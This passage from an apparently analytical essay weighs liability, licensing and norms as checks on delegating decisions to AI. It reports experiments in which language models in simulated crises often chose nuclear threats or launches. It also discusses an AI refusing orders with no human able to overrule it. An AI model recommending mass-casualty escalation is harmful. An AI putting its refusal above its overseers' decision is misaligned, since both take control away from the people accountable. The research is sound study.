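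Liability might reach these users more easily, because it doesn't need inspectors or a list of forbidden uses. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies. The SAFE AI Act would make developers pay for harm their models cause third parties through unintended actions.

If the developer pays for the model's mistakes, a hospital or bank that uses it may find it cheaper to drop human review, unless the developer passes on the cost or requires the review by contract. Nobody can sue for a tiny share of humanity's lost influence, so liability covers the patient who gets the wrong drug but not the gradual weakening of every patient's position as a voter or worker.

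Losing access to a market is another possible penalty. The MONITOR Act, a bill, would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. A country with many rich consumers could similarly require human review of decisions about its residents, wherever the company making those decisions is based. Foreign companies would then have to choose between the savings from delegation and that country's customers. The requirement would do little to protect people in other countries, because a company could keep human reviewers for one market and drop them everywhere else.

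Amodei wants export controls to keep advanced chips from China so that democracies can develop AI more slowly without being overtaken. In the two-state game, this could raise the payoff of a state that restrains alone above 1, making restraint less dangerous. But a penalty deters only if the other side can avoid it by holding back. If China loses the chips whether or not it keeps humans in charge, the controls give it no reason to keep them in charge.

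All of these measures depend on a government willing to use them, and governments will want to delegate too. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* suggests requiring Congress to approve major uses of AI by the executive, much as the Senate confirms senior officials. The proposal partly responds to the danger that AI will replace soldiers and civil servants, whose own values and interests limit what a president can do with them.

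Congress would be better placed than a foreign state to resist, because it stands to lose power and could withhold approval before the handover. But a majority loyal to the president might approve the system anyway, and a dictatorship has no independent legislature that could refuse.

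## Could a norm of human authority change what governments and firms want?

Fines and sabotage are meant to deter armies and firms that still want to delegate authority to AI. A norm of human authority would need less enforcement if it changed what they wanted. Suppose a player in a chess tournament secretly lets a computer choose the moves. The moves get better, but if the player wanted to win at chess, they have not done so. Constructivists can argue that some official decisions are similar, because people want a human to make them as well as a good result.

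To put this in the breach condition, split the gain from delegating into two parts:

*G* = *E* − *J*.

*E* is what the delegator gains in speed, money and accuracy by dropping human review, and *J* is what it loses because no person made the decision. *J* differs from *M*, the actor's own aversion to delegating, because a large *J* leaves little to gain, while an official with a large *M* still sees a tempting gain but recoils from taking it.

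### A court, a ministry and a trading firm

People want more from a court than correct answers. Someone facing prison wants a judge to listen, give reasons and take responsibility for the sentence. On the constructivist view, a ruling also gets its authority from the judge's office, and a program that produced the same words would only be predicting what a judge would say. If a court saves 30 per case by dropping the judge's review but loses 40 in *J*, then *G* is −10, and the court would keep its judges even if nobody would punish it for replacing them.

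A realist would answer that a state mainly needs the losing side to obey, and that people will obey machines too. Drivers already pay speeding fines that began with a camera and never reached a judge. Someone who has waited two years for a hearing might gladly accept a quick, accurate ruling from an AI. Constructivists can't dismiss this reply, because they hold that *J* depends on shared ideas, which can change. *J* is probably larger for a murder trial than for a parking dispute, and it could shrink for both once people have grown up with automated rulings.

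A court might also let judges sign rulings they haven't read. It would then get most of *E* while the public still believed that a person had decided. So *J* protects human authority only if people care about the judge's review, not just the signature, and can find out whether the review took place.

A ministry's work is more mixed. In the UK government's *Deputy Prime Minister speech at the OpenAI Frontiers Conference*, the minister estimates that AI could save one department about 240,000 days of administration a year, roughly the working time of 1,000 people. Officials could get much of that saving while still making the decisions themselves, so only part of it belongs in *E*.

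*J* is close to zero for calculating a pension, which computers have done for decades. It is larger for deciding whether to deport someone or close a hospital. An elected government claims the right to make such decisions because voters picked it and can remove it. If a model makes these decisions, voters can still dismiss the minister, but the decisions will change only if the next minister takes control of the model or stops using it.

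But citizens bear most of that loss, so *J* reduces the gain only to the extent that those deciding whether to delegate care about the loss. For a ruler who wants soldiers that cannot refuse orders, *J* is negative and therefore increases the gain.

The constructivist argument is weakest for a trading firm. A profit of a million pounds is worth the same whoever placed the trades, and algorithms already send orders to exchanges without a person approving each one. *J* is therefore about zero. The owners might come to value human judgement for its own sake, as some people prefer handmade furniture, but they would lose clients to firms with higher returns. Waltz's argument that competition eliminates the scrupulous applies fully here.

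The law can make a human part of what a firm is. Every British company must have at least one human director, so an AI cannot legally run a company alone. This constitutive rule is weak, since the director can approve whatever the AI recommends. Medical and legal practices have somewhat more to lose by delegating to AI, because patients may want a doctor's judgement and clients a lawyer they can hold responsible.

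### What governments have given up so far

Realists think we learn little from a promise that takes no sacrifice to keep. Constructivists reply that keeping such a promise can require sacrifice later. The delegates who banned gas shells in 1899 thought the ban hardly mattered, but later bans built on it.

In Peru in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control nuclear launches. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, count similar statements from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea. Leaders seldom want to give away their most important power, so they probably gave up little by making this promise.

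Washington and Beijing may have given up some advantage by promising to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites experiments suggesting that nuclear threats are more credible when automation reduces human control over them. But neither government can easily check what the other does, and the promise still allows AI to analyse a crisis and draft the president's options.

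The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons have produced even less. In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which already bans blinding lasers, met in Geneva for five days. Midway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots reported broad support for binding rules in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and rejected the word "negotiate" at the end. The parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its content or legal status. The talks will continue until 2028, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*.

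No state has had to give anything up under this agreement yet. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that American opposition had also raised doubts about the talks in September. A realist would expect powerful armies to resist rules on weapons they want, and would add that a state with no prospect of building those weapons can easily support a ban. But if wording didn't matter, Russia would have had no reason to fight over a single word. It may have expected negotiations to produce a rule that would limit its army or make it look bad.

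Laws on automated decisions impose clearer burdens. The European Union's data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions, such as explicit consent, but companies that rely on consent must still let people ask for a human to intervene. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied the rule to a German company that only calculated credit scores, provided that lenders relied heavily on the scores. The law can therefore cover some decisions in which a human does little more than approve an automated result.

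Both constructivists and realists can find support in the history of these laws. A French law of 1978 barred courts from judging someone's conduct on the basis of an automated personality profile. Courts gave up almost nothing at the time, since they had little such software. Similar limits later spread across Europe and now bind companies that could save money by ignoring them, which fits the constructivist idea of an early step that later binds. Realists can point to Britain, which inherited the EU rule and loosened it in 2025. It now allows most automated decisions as long as people can contest them and ask for human intervention, with stricter limits for sensitive data such as health records. Britain made this change as automation was becoming more useful, which is when realists expect restraint to weaken.

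Burnham's call for human control of AI has required Britain to give up little so far. Britain would give up more if, for example, Burnham stopped a ministry that was eager to automate benefits decisions from doing so.

These commitments fit the realist reading better. Governments accepted a promise about nuclear launch, which few of them wanted to delegate, and failed to agree even to negotiate about weapons that armies want. But the constructivist claim is about what happens later, and most of these commitments are recent. One sign of a norm would be governments denying that they violate it. If a ministry has automated its decisions but insists that an official still makes them, it is conceding that a machine shouldn't. Iraq's long refusal to admit using gas was similar evidence of a norm. But the ministry's denial could also let the norm disappear unnoticed, because the public would still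 believe that somebody was reviewing the decisions.

### Norms when the staff are machines

Norms exist in what people believe, say and refuse to do. Robert McNamara was appalled by advice to use nuclear weapons against China, and the planners who heard Samuel Cohen's proposal rejected it unanimously. If AI systems replace the people who draft options and carry out orders, there may be no one in those jobs to be appalled or refuse. Delegation could therefore weaken the norm against nuclear weapons, or any other norm, without anyone arguing against it.

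Experiments can partly answer whether AI systems would show similar restraint. Kenneth Payne, who studies war at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games with 329 turns in total. On each turn a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

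In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. (King's College London's announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), gives that figure for nuclear threats. The paper gives it for both the use of tactical weapons and nuclear threats.) In 76 per cent of games, a side threatened a large-scale nuclear attack. Claude and Gemini usually discussed nuclear weapons in purely practical terms, and no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Payne concludes that the nuclear taboo was "no impediment to nuclear escalation".

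GPT-5.2 was a partial exception. It seldom used nuclear weapons in games without a deadline, and it lost all such games against other models. When there was a deadline, it used them every time and won three-quarters of its games, though it tried to strike only military targets. Payne suspects that safety training had given the model a high threshold for escalation, which the prospect of certain defeat could overcome. If so, GPT-5.2 behaved as states do according to the weak realist claim.

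The experiment has serious limits. The side that escalated further gained territory, and enough territory won the game, however many people would have died. To represent accidents, the rules also turned some choices into more violent ones at random. A critic on an online forum objects in *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* that these accidents only ever made things worse. They caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars, after GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme. Games averaged about 16 turns, so even a model that rarely chose a nuclear strike could end up using one in most of its games. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026, when OpenAI's leading model is GPT-6.2 Astra.

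### Later tests

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) of Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, got a different result from a simulated border dispute between two nuclear powers. The AI players set their own aims and wrote their own moves, and they avoided war even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes began only when the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson suggest that the game's objective drives escalation, not the model's disposition, but they ran each version only a few times.

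Jensen and colleagues ran a much larger test without a game to win. They gave eight models 76 escalation scenarios and 75 scenarios on other nuclear questions, and collected about 380,000 answers. Each model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers on escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models chose nuclear threats more often, in 8 to 22 per cent of answers.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) isolates the case in which nobody can retaliate, which neither of these tests does. In its scenario, only one country has nuclear weapons, the model advises that country on the last move, and a launch guarantees victory. The prompt requires a win and does not mention civilians or morality. Five of the nine models launched in most runs, whether their side was losing, level or well ahead.

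GPT-5.2 took part in three of the studies, so its results show how much the setting matters.

| Study | What the model faced | Nuclear use by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | A policy question with no prize for winning | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne | A long contest with another nuclear power | 64% of games |
| Touchent | One move against a defenceless enemy | 93–100% of runs |

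A rate per game is not comparable with a rate per answer, but that difference cannot explain the gap between the first row and the last. The same model's output appears to support the taboo firmly in one study and show indifference to it in another. This makes Payne's result weaker evidence that AI systems lack the taboo altogether, but it is not very reassuring, because governments usually delegate decisions to win something.

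Touchent also varied the gain from launching. Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90 per cent of the English runs when its side was losing and could win only by a nuclear strike. It never launched when the sides were level or its own side was ahead. It behaved as if it had an aversion to launching that outweighed a small gain but usually not a large one.

### Could developers train the aversion in?

Training may already have produced some restraint. Claude Sonnet 4 repeatedly threatened large-scale nuclear attacks in Payne's games but never chose all-out nuclear war, and Payne thinks the model learned this limit. People outside the companies cannot easily tell how much of a model's restraint comes from deliberate safety training and how much comes from the text it was trained on.

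The language of that text may matter. With its side well ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. Touchent then kept the prompt in English and told the model which language to reason in. It launched in 93 per cent of runs when reasoning in English and 37 per cent when reasoning in Japanese, where it more often mentioned moral costs and the loss of millions of lives. In the original English runs, the model launched in 1 of the 13 where it used moral vocabulary and 11 of the 17 where it didn't. The moral words may not have caused the restraint, but the pattern suggests that developers could strengthen an aversion by changing how a model reasons.

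A trained aversion would have some advantages over a human one. A developer could copy it into every system it sold, and it would not be lost when someone retired or weakened by worries about promotion. Developers could also train a system to hand certain decisions back to people, as the prescription system in Utah did when it passed a refill request to a doctor.

To help guard a norm, the aversion would have to be much more stable than the tests have found. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model each escalation question five times, it gave the same answer every time for only 43 per cent of the questions. On 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

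It would also be hard to prove to a rival that a system had the aversion. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, compare this with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Inspectors could measure neutron emissions to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical. No such measurement shows what an AI system will refuse to do, and research into how models work internally has not yet produced evidence that all experts would accept.

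Buyers' incentives are a bigger problem. A general who wants an obedient system will not choose one that refuses, and a trading firm will avoid one that keeps asking for human approval if a competitor's does not. Governments could require the aversion by law, but only if people held the norm firmly enough to pass and enforce that law. A developer could also remove the aversion from a million copies of a model with one update, whereas changing a norm among humans means persuading many people, often over decades.

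Training an AI to refuse orders can also conflict with the norm. If the AI rejects a government's decision and no human can overrule it, the AI is exercising the authority that the norm is meant to reserve for humans. A refusal fits the norm only if it returns the decision to people, who may then decide to launch.
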